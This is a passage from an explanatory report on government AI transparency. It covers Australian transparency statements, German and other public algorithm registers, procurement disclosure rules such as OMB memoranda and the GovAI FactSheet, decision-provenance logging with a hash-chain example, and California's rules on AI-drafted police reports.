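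Six months after the deadline, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tried to find the statements as an interested member of the public would. They had no central list, so they searched the web and then went through agencies' websites one by one. With some help from the Digital Transformation Agency, they gathered 110 statements. They found none for 30 other bodies that the policy might bind.

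In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) counted 173 eligible bodies in November 2025 and found no statement for 72 (42%). The agency told them that the policy bound 92 bodies and that all had complied. But its list of compliant bodies included one that had closed in 2014, according to the government directory.

Most of the disagreement is about who has to publish. According to Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, the policy exempts defence, intelligence and corporate bodies (legally separate from the Commonwealth), and the agency considers some of the 30 bodies to be outside its scope. The agency is probably right about many of them, but the 30 include the National Disability Insurance Agency, which funds support for disabled people. A statement from it would matter more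 to the public than one from, say, the Royal Australian Mint.

The statements themselves are often uninformative. Of the 110 that Weatherall and colleagues read:

- 14 said the body did not use AI, and another five left it unclear.
- 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard instead of describing what the body did.
- 14 did not address human oversight, seven of them from bodies that used AI.

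The Treasury's statement shows how an agency can follow the rule and disclose almost nothing. It says that no AI the Treasury uses deals directly with people or significantly affects them without a human stepping in. This could mean that the public never encounters the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them a great deal and an official checks the result. The Treasury took this wording from the standard, which combines the three questions, so the evaluators recommended that agencies answer each one separately. The trademark office, IP Australia, did better by explaining that the public uses a fully automated tool to check trademarks.

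Pan and colleagues found that the typical statement was about 500 words long and required a college reading level. Every statement discussed the rules the agency follows, usually at some length, but only 41% defined AI.

The government responded by making the statements easier to find. On 31 March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a central list, with statements from all 94 bodies it now considered bound and 20 that had published voluntarily. The list fixed the problem that had taken the researchers the most time. It did little for quality, because the agency does not validate the statements, as it warns readers in *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026). Since December 2025 a new version of the policy has also required agencies to keep an internal register of certain AI uses and assess their impact, but they do not have to publish the register or the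 assessments.

Agencies must review their statements at least once a year, but the current page does not show what an agency previously promised. To preserve earlier versions, ANU Cybernetics, a group at the Australian National University, copies every statement daily. By mid-2026, its *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* had recorded 436 changes since the previous November.

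Some changes remove important assurances. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*, in April 2026 the department dropped a promise that people contacting it would not deal with a chatbot. It now rules out automated decisions, which is a different commitment. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* reports that the department disclosed several new uses of AI in February but dropped an assurance that staff check everything one of its AI tools produces. An AI model writes these summaries, so readers should compare the two versions of a department's statement before relying on them.

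### Germany's two platforms

Germany has no national register, but it has at least five separate federal and state initiatives. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* audits the two main ones. The first, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities", or MaKI), lists AI in public administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use and had 115 by May 2026, plus 205 that were planned, in development or being phased out. The second, Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists 1,305 AI projects, mostly from research and industry.

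The researchers made a checklist from the requirements in a 2025 proposal for a national register, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible for an outsider to check, then grouped the items under the register's goals, such as strengthening trust and allowing oversight.

Both platforms covered basic facts, such as a system's purpose and owner, reasonably well, but covered risk poorly. MaKI gives some systems a risk category without explaining it. It also has fields for data protection assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no reason given. Neither platform lets a reader comment on an individual entry. The researchers found no entries from the federal police or the federal criminal police, although German police forces reportedly use AI.

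The audit was less conclusive about whether the platforms stay up to date. Neither publishes a duty to update entries, a deadline for entries or a description of how they are checked. The researchers also could not tell whether the platforms keep earlier versions. Such rules might exist internally, but readers cannot tell how old an entry's information is.

The scores should be read with some care because the checklist gives every item equal weight. MaKI lost as many points for omitting an institution's logo as for omitting the results of a fundamental rights assessment. The researchers acknowledge this, and their written findings are more useful than their charts. Their main criticism is that MaKI exists to help officials find and reuse each other's systems, which is reasonable but different from informing the public.

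### Ten registers side by side

| Register | Legal force | Scope and main exemptions | Entries | Updates and old versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki | Voluntary | Systems the city itself runs | 8 in 2021 | Amsterdam removed two entries without giving a reason |
| New York City | Local law | Tools that materially affect the public | 86 for 2025 | New list every year |
| California | State law | High-risk systems; courts, legislature, University of California and local bodies exempt | 8 in 2026 | Second report corrected the first |
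| Netherlands | No legal duty; ministries have promised to register | Any public body; authorities may withhold details that would help fraudsters | 1,507 in mid-2026 | Authorities edit their own entries, sometimes years late |
| United Kingdom | Government policy | Central government; intelligence agencies exempt, councils and police voluntary | 136 in August 2026 | Update due after a substantive change; no penalty |
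| United States | Statute | Federal agencies; Defense Department, intelligence agencies and national security systems exempt | 3,611 for 2025 | New list every year, without reliable identifiers to link them |
| Canada | Government commitment | Federal departments and agencies, 42 of them with entries | 409 in the first version | Second version due by the end of 2026 |
| EU database | EU law | High-risk systems; police, migration and border entries closed to the public | Not open in early 2026 | No public version yet |
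| Australia | Government policy | One statement per agency; defence, intelligence and corporate bodies exempt | 114 in March 2026 | Yearly review; a university keeps old versions |
| Germany (MaKI) | Voluntary | Public administration | About 320 in May 2026, 115 in use | No published update duty; unclear whether old versions survive |

A legal requirement does not guarantee a complete register. California's law produced an empty inventory, while the Dutch register grew to about 1,500 entries without a law requiring it. A statute still makes a register harder to abandon, and it gives reporters a rule to cite when an agency has plainly broken it.

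City and national registers are fairly similar. New York City and the US government both publish yearly under a legal requirement, while Amsterdam and the Dutch state both relied on voluntary participation. The clearest difference is in the questions they include. Among the national lists, only the US one has a question about appeals, but a shared standard that the Eurocities network wrote for cities covers both how people can object to a system and how humans can intervene. It also requires a description of the training data, for which the Dutch national standard has no separate field. However, cities adopt the Eurocities standard voluntarily and may answer in free text, so a vague sentence is enough to fill a field.

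City registers also cover only the systems that the city runs, a limit Cath and Jansen objected to. In the Dutch national register, an Amsterdam resident can at least search in one place for algorithms used by the city, national agencies and the police, provided that each authority has registered them.

### Internal discipline and public scrutiny

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* reports a recurring finding that registers work better as internal management tools than as a means of public scrutiny. The main evidence is Nieuwenhuizen's Dutch study, in which filling in entries made civil servants examine their systems, while outside watchdogs found the completed entries of limited use. MaKI and Australia's members-only library fit this pattern, since both mainly serve officials.

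The internal benefit is less certain than this suggests. The Dutch tax authority had registered some of its algorithms, but its regulator still found gaps. California's corrections department reported COMPAS as high-risk only after reporters challenged its first answer.

Outsiders have also made good use of registers. FedScoop exposed the late listing of the DHS translation tool by comparing two versions of the inventory, and researchers used successive inventories to trace systems that American agencies had moved out of the top risk category. In Australia, the evaluators asked for a central list of statements in February 2026, and the government published one in March, though it may already have been planning to.

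In most of these cases the outsiders were journalists or researchers who already knew of a system from elsewhere or had an older version to compare. Claimants who won an appeal because of a register entry are much harder to find. So the claim seems right about ordinary residents but too pessimistic about specialists, who can act on a resident's behalf. The two benefits are connected, because officials have more reason to check an answer if somebody might later prove it wrong.

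Specialists could do more if registers kept their old entries. The Digital Transformation Agency already has links to all 114 Australian statements and says its central list could help track major updates. It could save a dated copy of each statement whenever it changes, as the university does.

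## Disclosure through government purchasing

Registers depend on officials noticing that they use AI and recording it. Buying software creates records anyway, because an authority has to describe what it wants, choose a supplier and sign a contract. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that most public-sector AI comes from private vendors, so these records could reveal systems missing from a register.

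Authorities have often bought AI without learning much about it. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as the training data or which facts about a person the software used. Some fields in today's registers are probably blank because the authority never obtained the information when it bought the system.

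### Five points where AI can come to light

Suppose the benefits office in the rent example is buying its risk model.

| Point | What the paperwork could reveal | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | That the office wants software to rank claims | The public |
| Supplier's declaration | How the supplier built and tested the model, and whose AI it contains | The office |
| Contract clause | What the office may test, which logs it can get and what the supplier must report | The office and the supplier |
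| Published contract | Supplier, price and general purpose, often without the commercial details | The public |
| Change notice | That the supplier has replaced the model, or added AI to software already in use | Whoever manages the contract |

The public sees the two documents with the least detail about how the system works, but a journalist can learn from them which other documents to request.

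Published contracts are useful for tracking spending. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) used federal contracts to show that AI spending had grown significantly and partly matched the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. But a contract for a large software package may not mention the AI it includes, and no contract shows whether caseworkers use what the agency bought.

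### Memorandum M-25-22 and its exceptions

The main US federal rules are in memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). They apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. OMB addresses the rules to agencies, so vendors have to disclose only what an agency asks for. OMB's instructions to ask are much firmer for some disclosures than for others.

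| Subject | What OMB tells agencies to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact use | State in the solicitation (the US term for a tender document) that the AI will or may have one | "When practicable, agencies must" |
| Documents | Tell vendors what they will have to supply for a high-impact use | "must" |
| Testing | Secure the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly | "must" |
| New AI features | Have the vendor give notice before adding them | "should consider, where relevant" |
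| AI a vendor uses to do the work | Decide whether to require disclosure | "determine whether" |

The notice in the solicitation could be the most useful disclosure for outsiders because it comes before the purchase, when a campaign group could still object. But it depends on the agency recognising that a use is high-impact, and agencies have classified their systems inconsistently in the federal inventory.

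Agencies must also run independent evaluations on data they have defined themselves, which the vendor should not be able to see. If the vendor does the testing, it must report in enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce the results, where practicable. Contracts must not prevent an agency from "internally disclosing" the results, but OMB does not give agencies a similar right to publish them.

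M-25-22 does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems, most research, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally. For example, if a company processes claims for an agency and the company's staff choose to draft letters with a chatbot, the agency learns of this only if it decided to ask.

The exception for common commercial products probably matters most. It covers products that are widely available to the public and have substantial purposes other than AI. OMB gives the example of a word processor that suggests text or corrects spelling, which would be exempt unless an agency used it mainly for its AI. The rules would therefore apply to the benefits office's risk model, but probably not to the summarising button in its word processor. Agencies also report such products only as ticks in the inventory's separate off-the-shelf file, so the same tool can go without detailed disclosure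 in both purchasing and the inventory.

There seems to be no public audit of how many federal contracts contain the terms M-25-22 requires, so people outside government can't tell whether the memo has changed what agencies know.

### The 2025 memorandum on "unbiased" AI

A later memorandum, M-26-04, closes part of the gap for a reason that has little to do with benefit claims. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires the large language models that agencies buy, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to be truthful and ideologically neutral. To carry it out, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request four things from every vendor:

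- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, usually called a "card", which often describes training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

This applies to solicitations after 11 December 2025, including those for software with a language model built in. A supplier of a word processor with a summarising button would have to comply, at least when its contract is next up for renewal. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an instruction to its buyers in May, and the Pentagon sent guidance to its purchasing leaders in October, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

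Most of these documents would be the same for every customer, so they would not show how an agency uses the model. Agencies can ask for more if their planned use requires it, including the hidden instructions that tell a model how to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory. Those instructions could matter a great deal when a model summarizes a claimant's evidence. But OMB limits extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles, and it does not list missing facts among those matters.

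### The AI FactSheet that began in San José

Federal agencies are large customers, but a small city has little power to make a software company answer questions. Vendors were reluctant to answer San José's questions about privacy and data use, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition*. City staff found that other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition. In March 2024 the coalition published a standard form, the AI FactSheet, so that every member would ask vendors the same questions. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies.

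The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions. It covers the system's purpose, training and test data, performance, bias, the conditions in which it works badly, and whether people can overrule its outputs. One field is about updates: "Will the user have a choice in moving to the updated model". Another covers whether an independent party has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study.

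More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors use the form, according to Kuehnert and colleagues. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors generally have to fill one in to join the coalition or sell to its members.

Kuehnert and colleagues provide the best evidence of what buyers get from vendor disclosure. They scored 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine on the vendor side and ten in government. Vendors described the intended use best, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score for it. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

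The forms were no better at reporting performance. Twenty-one gave no results, although 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A benefits office would need to know whether the other 10% were spelling mistakes or missing documents, and whether the test cases resembled those of its own claimants.

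Some vendors understandably treated the form as advertising, since a public registry is a place to find customers. They also worried that public records laws would let competitors see their answers. Others had built their product on another company's model and did not know what was in its training data. Buyers did not always ask for more information, either. One city finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only whether the product solved the problem.

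The coalition's own review mostly checks that the form is complete, so it does not catch uninformative answers. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest treating the form as the start of a conversation, followed by audits, pilots and tests. For example, if a vendor says it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who does the reviewing. This is a sensible use of the form, but the buyer needs the time and knowledge to ask such questions. The study also does not show whether any agency rejected a product because of a bad answer, which would be the clearest sign that the form affects purchases.

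### The EU's model contract clauses

European buyers can copy contract terms that a network of public purchasers developed. Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken drafted the 2023 version, with a disclaimer that it was not an official EU document (Naves (2023), *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*). The network updated the clauses in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a commentary and two voluntary versions, one for high-risk systems and a "light" one for other systems.

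According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, only the high-risk version contains detailed audit terms and provisions for an AI register. These would help an authority that later has to fill in a register entry. The high-risk version also requires the supplier to assess the system's conformity before delivery.

Because the high-risk version follows the AI Act, it should also give buyers the logging that the Act requires, even before the legal duty starts in December 2027. A buyer could also go further than the Act by requiring the system to record each output and the official who reviewed it, and the supplier to keep those records until the time for appeals has passed.

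Most purchases will probably not include these terms. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, expects most buyers to use the light version, which has no default terms on registers, compliance or audits. He warns in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that buyers who start from the light version may leave out protections they need unless they know both versions. For example, a supplier could offer an asylum summariser on light terms by declaring it merely preparatory. There does not seem to be a public count of contracts that use either version.

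### Britain's optional questions

The UK government takes a lighter approach. In March 2024 the Cabinet Office's *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024) gave buyers "optional questions" about whether suppliers had used AI in their bids or would use it to deliver the service. The February 2025 update, *PPN 017* (2025), is an information note for central departments, their agencies and other national public bodies, but not for councils, which make many decisions about housing and care.

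For someone affected by a decision, AI in the delivery of the service matters far more than AI in the bid. If a company assesses disability claims for the government and drafts its reports with a chatbot, a question at the tender stage could bring that to light years before anyone thought of a transparency record. But Sanchez-Graells thought the 2024 policy was mainly concerned with false statements that AI might introduce into text, and titled his criticism *Did you use AI to write this tender? What? Just asking!*

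Because the question is optional, a file that does not mention AI could mean that the supplier uses none or that the buyer did not ask. The government does not appear to publish how often buyers ask or what suppliers answer. The check is stricter when departments seek money for an in-scope tool, because they must first promise a transparency record.

### When the supplier changes the model

Even an excellent declaration describes the product only as it was on the day of the sale. The supplier can later replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust its filters without changing the product's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how well outsiders can track such changes at nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and at seven services that host models.

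The nine developers were scored on up to 29 questions about version numbers, change logs, safety tests and similar matters. The average was 44% of the available points, ranging from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. All nine gave their models version labels, and seven published numerical safety results. But no outsider could confirm that the model answering a request was the one the developer had tested. Only Anthropic met the easier condition of naming the exact version it had evaluated, and it did so only partly.

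Model names can also be misleading. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. An authority that tested it at the start and recorded only the name would not know which version had summarised a particular claim. The host matters too. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have, so the same model can behave differently depending on where an agency buys it.

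One researcher scored and a second checked the evidence, both using only public information. A large government customer may get better notice under its contract. Still, the study shows that agencies cannot rely on public documents for such notice and have to negotiate it. It also shows that better records are feasible, since the hosting service Replicate gives each version a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later check that it is getting an identical copy.

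The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has been adding a requirement to its contracts that suppliers give notice of material changes to AI systems. Its first draft, in early 2026, required 30 days' written warning before a material change such as replacing a language model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, is weaker on this point. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens safeguards, or makes the model less accurate or effective.

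So the supplier decides whether the change made things worse. If it installs a newer model that writes shorter summaries and scores better on every test, it might reasonably report nothing, even though the shorter summaries might leave out more of the claimants' letters. Abraham and Bucknall propose a simpler rule for such changes, which would require the provider to disclose any change to components such as hidden instructions, filters or tools within a fixed period, whether or not it thought the change harmful. They would reserve full retesting for large shifts in what the model can do.

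All these notices go to the buyer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies also give public notice when an update significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned, because the agency is then applying a different rule in practice. Public notice would help claimants more, but an agency can announce only the changes that its supplier reports or its own tests detect.

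### Tools that arrive without a purchase

Some AI bypasses the purchasing office. Officials can use a free chatbot in a browser, as New York's environmental department did to draw an icon, and an office may be using a free trial routinely before anyone negotiates a contract. OMB exempts models under a free open-source licence from M-26-04, although it says agencies should examine them before use. A subscription bought with a government payment card leaves a payment record, but the buyer usually accepts the vendor's standard terms. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI enters government in these ways.

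When an agency buys AI through a reseller, its contract is with a company that may know little about the model. OMB concedes that the information available then depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate".

AI added through a software update is the hardest to track through purchasing, because the agency bought the software long ago. M-25-22 only requires agencies to consider asking for notice of new AI features, and a contract for an ordinary word processor may not count as an AI contract. The new GSA clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain AI, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. If they do not, the benefits office may not learn that its software has a summarising assistant until a caseworker uses it.

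### What suppliers object to

Suppliers' most persuasive objection is that they cannot disclose what they do not know. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, told GSA that most of its members build on or use other companies' models, so they cannot guarantee that a model is neutral or make its developer reveal the intermediate steps behind an answer. GSA partly addressed this objection. Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. But if a supplier cannot find out how its own product reaches an answer, that is worth disclosing, especially to an office that will use the product to refuse claims.

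ACT (2026), which represents app developers, argued that the cost of complying would fall disproportionately on small firms, and asked GSA to match the requirements to the amount and sensitivity of the data involved. GSA narrowed the clause to AI that the government is buying. It also limited suppliers' liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause to 25% of the order. Matching requirements to data has a weakness, though, because a model can do serious harm with a few ordinary facts, such as an address that does not match an older record.

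Confidentiality is easier to deal with. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. An agency can also test a product on its own cases and learn how often it fails without learning how it works. ACT's request that GSA preserve standard commercial terms is more troubling, because those terms may restrict such testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restrict performance testing in their terms or ban competing uses so broadly that the ban could cover testing. An agency that accepted such terms unchanged could give up the testing rights that M-25-22 tells it to secure.

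GSA's final clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time. If the benefits office had the same right, it could run the summariser on a few hundred old claims and count how often the summaries left out a letter that mattered.

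## Logging AI's part in a single decision

The benefits office needs a record of what each system did at the time with the rent claim that the office refused. Without that record, it could not tell the woman who made the claim whether the summariser left out her landlord's letter. Tests on old claims would not show this. A research group at the University of Cambridge has developed two ideas about what such a record should contain.

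### Decision provenance and reviewability

The first idea, decision provenance, comes from *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018). It builds on data provenance, the practice of recording where data came from, where it went and what happened to it on the way. Scientists use data provenance so that others can repeat their work. Decision provenance applies the same methods to decisions, recording the inputs, the decision itself and its later effects across every system and organisation involved.

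The rent claim could easily involve several organisations. The older address may have come from another department, and a supplier may run the summariser on its own servers. Singh and colleagues point out that people usually can't follow data once it passes from one organisation to another. One wrong address could then lead to wrong decisions in three offices without anyone noticing the common cause.

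There are two ways to capture the data. In *disclosed* provenance, developers add code to an application to record events they choose. In *observed* provenance, the underlying platform, such as the operating system, records data passing between applications. Disclosed provenance would give the benefits office a tidy record of its risk model, but would miss an official who pasted the evidence into a chatbot. Observed provenance might catch that, but the log would be enormous and would cover much else that staff do.

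The second idea is reviewability. Cobbe and colleagues took it from English administrative law, in which judges mostly ask whether an authority followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right answer. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own records:

- Commissioning: what problem the office wanted to solve, what it bought and how it assessed the risks.
- Model building: which past claims the developers used, how they prepared them and how they tested the model.
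- Decision-making: how the office set the system up, what happened in each case and what followed from the decision.
- Investigation: what auditors found and what the office disclosed to outsiders.

The log of a single claim is part of the decision-making stage. Cobbe and colleagues stress that it should record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from the manual. They also warn that incomplete records can make a fault appear to lie in the wrong place. If the benefits office logged only its officials' clicks, an appeal judge would think the official careless and might never learn that managers had allowed five minutes per claim.

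### Entities, activities and agents

If several organisations each hold part of the record, they need a common format. Singh and colleagues suggest PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets many of the web's technical standards. PROV describes any history using three kinds of item:

- An *entity* is a thing, such as a letter, a database record or a score.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as scoring a claim.
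- An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity. It need not be an AI agent.

Standard relations connect the items. In the rent claim, the summarising run (an activity) used forty pages of evidence and generated a one-page summary (both entities). The decision used the summary and generated the refusal letter. The official made the decision on behalf of the benefits office (both agents). A computer could follow these links from the refusal letter back to the evidence.

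The links alone would mislead the judge, though. The landlord's letter was among the forty pages, so the links connect it to the refusal as if the official had taken it into account. The judge could see that the summary left out the letter only by reading the summary itself. A useful log therefore has to keep the content of important items as well as the links between them.

### A log of the rent claim

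The log below is invented, and it goes well beyond what the EU AI Act clearly requires of high-risk systems.

| Event | Entry | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data received | Forty pages, including the landlord's letter; an older address from another department | Did the office have the letter? | Was the older address ever right? |
| Model version | Risk model 4.2 | Which model scored the claim? | Did anyone test it on claims like hers? |
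| Score | 71 out of 100 | How risky did her claim look? | Which facts raised the score? |
| Threshold | 65 | Why did the claim go for checking? | Who chose 65, and why? |
| Summary shown | Full text and summariser version | What did the official see about the letter? | Why did the tool omit it? |
| Documents opened | Summary and bank statements | Did the official open the letter? | Did the official read what was open? |
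| Time spent | 4 minutes on the summary | How long was it on screen? | Was the official reading or on the phone? |
| Decision | Refused by a named official | Who decided? | Would the official have refused without the AI? |
| Reason | "Address not confirmed" | What was the stated ground? | Was it the real one? |
| Appeal | Allowed, after the judge read the letter | Did someone correct the decision? | How many people in her position never appealed? |

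The entries on the summary and the opened documents are the most useful to the claimant, because together they show that the office received the letter but, as far as the system recorded, the official never saw it.

The office has to save the summary because it may be unable to recreate it. A language model can produce different text from the same input, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time of the appeal. But if the office has kept version 4.2 of the risk model, it can run the claim again with the correct address. If the score then falls from 71 to 48, which is below the threshold, the address mismatch caused her claim to be sent for checking.

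Nobody can rerun an official's judgement as they might rerun an AI system. The log records what information was available and what appeared on the screen, but not what persuaded the official. The official may have decided to refuse the claim on seeing that it was flagged, or may have been going to refuse it even after reading the letter. Singh and colleagues accept that technical means cannot capture what employees intend or think, so someone has to write it down. But people can tidy up their reasons afterwards, and an AI assistant may have drafted the reason in the log.

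The office could narrow the gap by having officials record a provisional view before they see any AI output. If an official changed the entry from "accept" to "refuse" after opening the AI summary, that would be fairly strong evidence that the summary influenced that decision. Recording a view first would take up much of the time the summary was meant to save, so an office would probably do it only for a sample of claims.

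### Estimating influence from many decisions

Comparing groups of decisions measures AI's influence better, because it does not depend on anyone's account of their own reasoning. For example, an office could randomly assign 2,000 similar claims so that officials see an AI summary for half of them and only the original evidence for the rest.

| Group | Claims | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
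| With summary | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Without summary | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

The summaries appear to raise the refusal rate by four percentage points. In groups this size, chance could shift the gap by about three points either way, so the true effect is probably between one and seven points.

Four points is the net effect, so the summaries may have changed more decisions than that. For example, they might have led officials to refuse 70 claims they would otherwise have accepted and to accept 30 they would otherwise have refused. If the rates are right, at least 40 of the 180 people refused in the first group (22%) would have succeeded without the summary, but the experiment cannot show which ones.

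AI can influence a decision without making it wrong. The summaries may have helped officials spot real problems in some of those claims, so the office would need experienced staff to reread the files before deciding whether the extra refusals were mistakes.

Offices that are reluctant to experiment on live claims could give the same closed files to two groups of officials, showing one group a score of 40 and the other a score of 71. Any clear difference in their decisions would come from the score. No claimant would be affected, but officials who know it is a test may read more carefully than usual.

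Ordinary logs allow a rougher comparison around the threshold. A claim that scores 64 is much like one that scores 66, but only the second is sent for checking. Suppose officials refuse 30 of 500 claims scoring 60 to 64 (6%) and 75 of 500 scoring 65 to 69 (15%). Most of the nine-point gap probably comes from the check, although the second group was already slightly riskier. The comparison works only if the office also logs the claims the model did not select, and it gives little information about claims that score far from the threshold, such as 20 or 95.

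### Making changes to the log visible

The office that keeps the log may later have reason to regret what is in it. A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. Each new record gets a code calculated from its own content and the code before it:

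h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))

Here h_i is the code for record number i, and H is the hash function. In a toy version with small numbers, each code is the remainder when 7 times the record plus 3 times the previous code is divided by 101. The first record has no previous code, so it uses 0.

| Record | Original value | Original code | After someone changes the score | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
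| Score | 71 | 93 | 91 | 31 |
| Threshold | 65 | 27 | 65 | 43 |
| Minutes on summary | 4 | 8 | 4 | 56 |

If someone raised the score to 91 to make the check look better justified, every later code would change too. An auditor who recalculated the chain would find that the stored codes no longer matched. The toy formula is easy to cheat, but real hash functions are designed to prevent this.

The chain does not stop someone with full control of the log from changing the score and recalculating all the codes. The office can guard against this by regularly sending the latest code to an outsider, such as an auditor. If the auditor received an 8 on the day of the decision, a chain that now ends in 56 is evidence of tampering. The auditor can also use the outside copy to check whether anyone has cut records off the end, because the shortened chain would still be valid.

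Privacy law may eventually require the office to delete the claimant's documents. If the office stores the documents separately and puts only their codes in the chain, the chain will still work after the documents are deleted.

A hash chain cannot detect a record that was false when someone entered it, or an event that nobody logged. It would not have preserved the notes that Canadian visa officers typed into Chinook, because those notes never reached the official file. The best check for missing events is a second log kept by someone else. If the supplier's servers recorded a summary for the rent claim but the office's log did not, an auditor would know to ask why.

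### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

American police forces use Draft One, an AI tool whose maker chose not to keep the most important record. The maker, Axon, also sells Tasers and body cameras. Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the audio, but not the video, from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer fills in bracketed gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that the report is accurate and adds the text to the official report. Prosecutors may rely on that report when they decide whether to charge someone.

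The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, studied police records and Axon's manuals and found that Axon's report-writing software saved neither the first draft nor any later version (EFF, 2025). An Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. If an officer's report included a threatening gesture by a suspect, nobody could tell afterwards whether the officer had seen it or the software had inferred it from the conversation.

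Another Axon employee argued that officers do not have to save every draft they write in a word processor either. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while Draft One adds a second. That is a good argument for keeping the software's first draft, but a weaker one for keeping each of the officer's later edits.

Draft One's audit log recorded little more than when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not even list the reports officers had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. Axon had been tracking the reports internally and exported a list for one Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's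 request.

### California's rule on first drafts

California then passed a law, SB 524, that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the copy in a database of AI laws, AGORA's *California SB 524*, it requires police agencies to do four things when officers use AI to write an official report:

- name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of the report
- have the officer sign to confirm that the facts are true
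- keep the first draft for as long as the official report
- keep an audit trail, for the same period, that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it drew on

The law allows the disclosure on each page or in the body of the text. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) describes a notice at the bottom of every page, which is slightly stricter than the law requires.

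The first draft is the most useful record the law provides. A defence lawyer can compare it with the final report and see, for example, whether the software or the officer wrote "threatening gesture". But the audit trail would give an appeal judge in the rent case little information, because it does not have to include the model version, the instructions the model followed, the time the officer spent reviewing the draft or any edits between the first draft and the last. The law also has no penalty of its own, and agencies do not have to report whether they comply.

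Lawmakers had considered stricter terms. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists a narrower audit trail among the Assembly's amendments. The Police Officers Research Association of California, a lobbying group, told KVPR that the original bill would have made agencies keep and separately label every draft and interim version, which it considered too great a burden on short-staffed forces. The final law spares agencies most of that work but still requires them to keep the most important draft.

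When the law passed, EFF expected it to cause major problems for agencies that used Draft One. Axon responded by changing the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that saves the original draft and a report that lets administrators download saved drafts. Agencies can now also get an overview of how all their officers use the tool, which EFF could not find in 2025. Axon built the draft-saving feature for the new laws in a few months, so the earlier design was evidently a choice.

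Draft saving is off by default because Axon did not want to store drafts before agencies had updated their policies. A California agency that never turns it on would have to keep first drafts some other way or break the law. Administrators can also choose to delete drafts along with the camera footage. Axon warns that this setting would destroy drafts too early if an agency keeps its reports longer than its footage.

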